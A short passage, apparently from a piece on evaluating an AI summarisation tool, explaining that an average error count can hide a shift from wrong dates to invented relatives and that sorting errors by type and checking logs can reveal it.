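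The average also doesn't show what kinds of errors the tool makes. If a tool prevents 40 wrong dates but invents 40 relatives, the total number of errors stays the same, even though an invented relative can lead to somebody losing their home help. Reviewers could detect the rise in invented relatives by sorting the errors by type. To stop it, the provider would still have to check the logs of some of those summaries to find out where the relatives came from.
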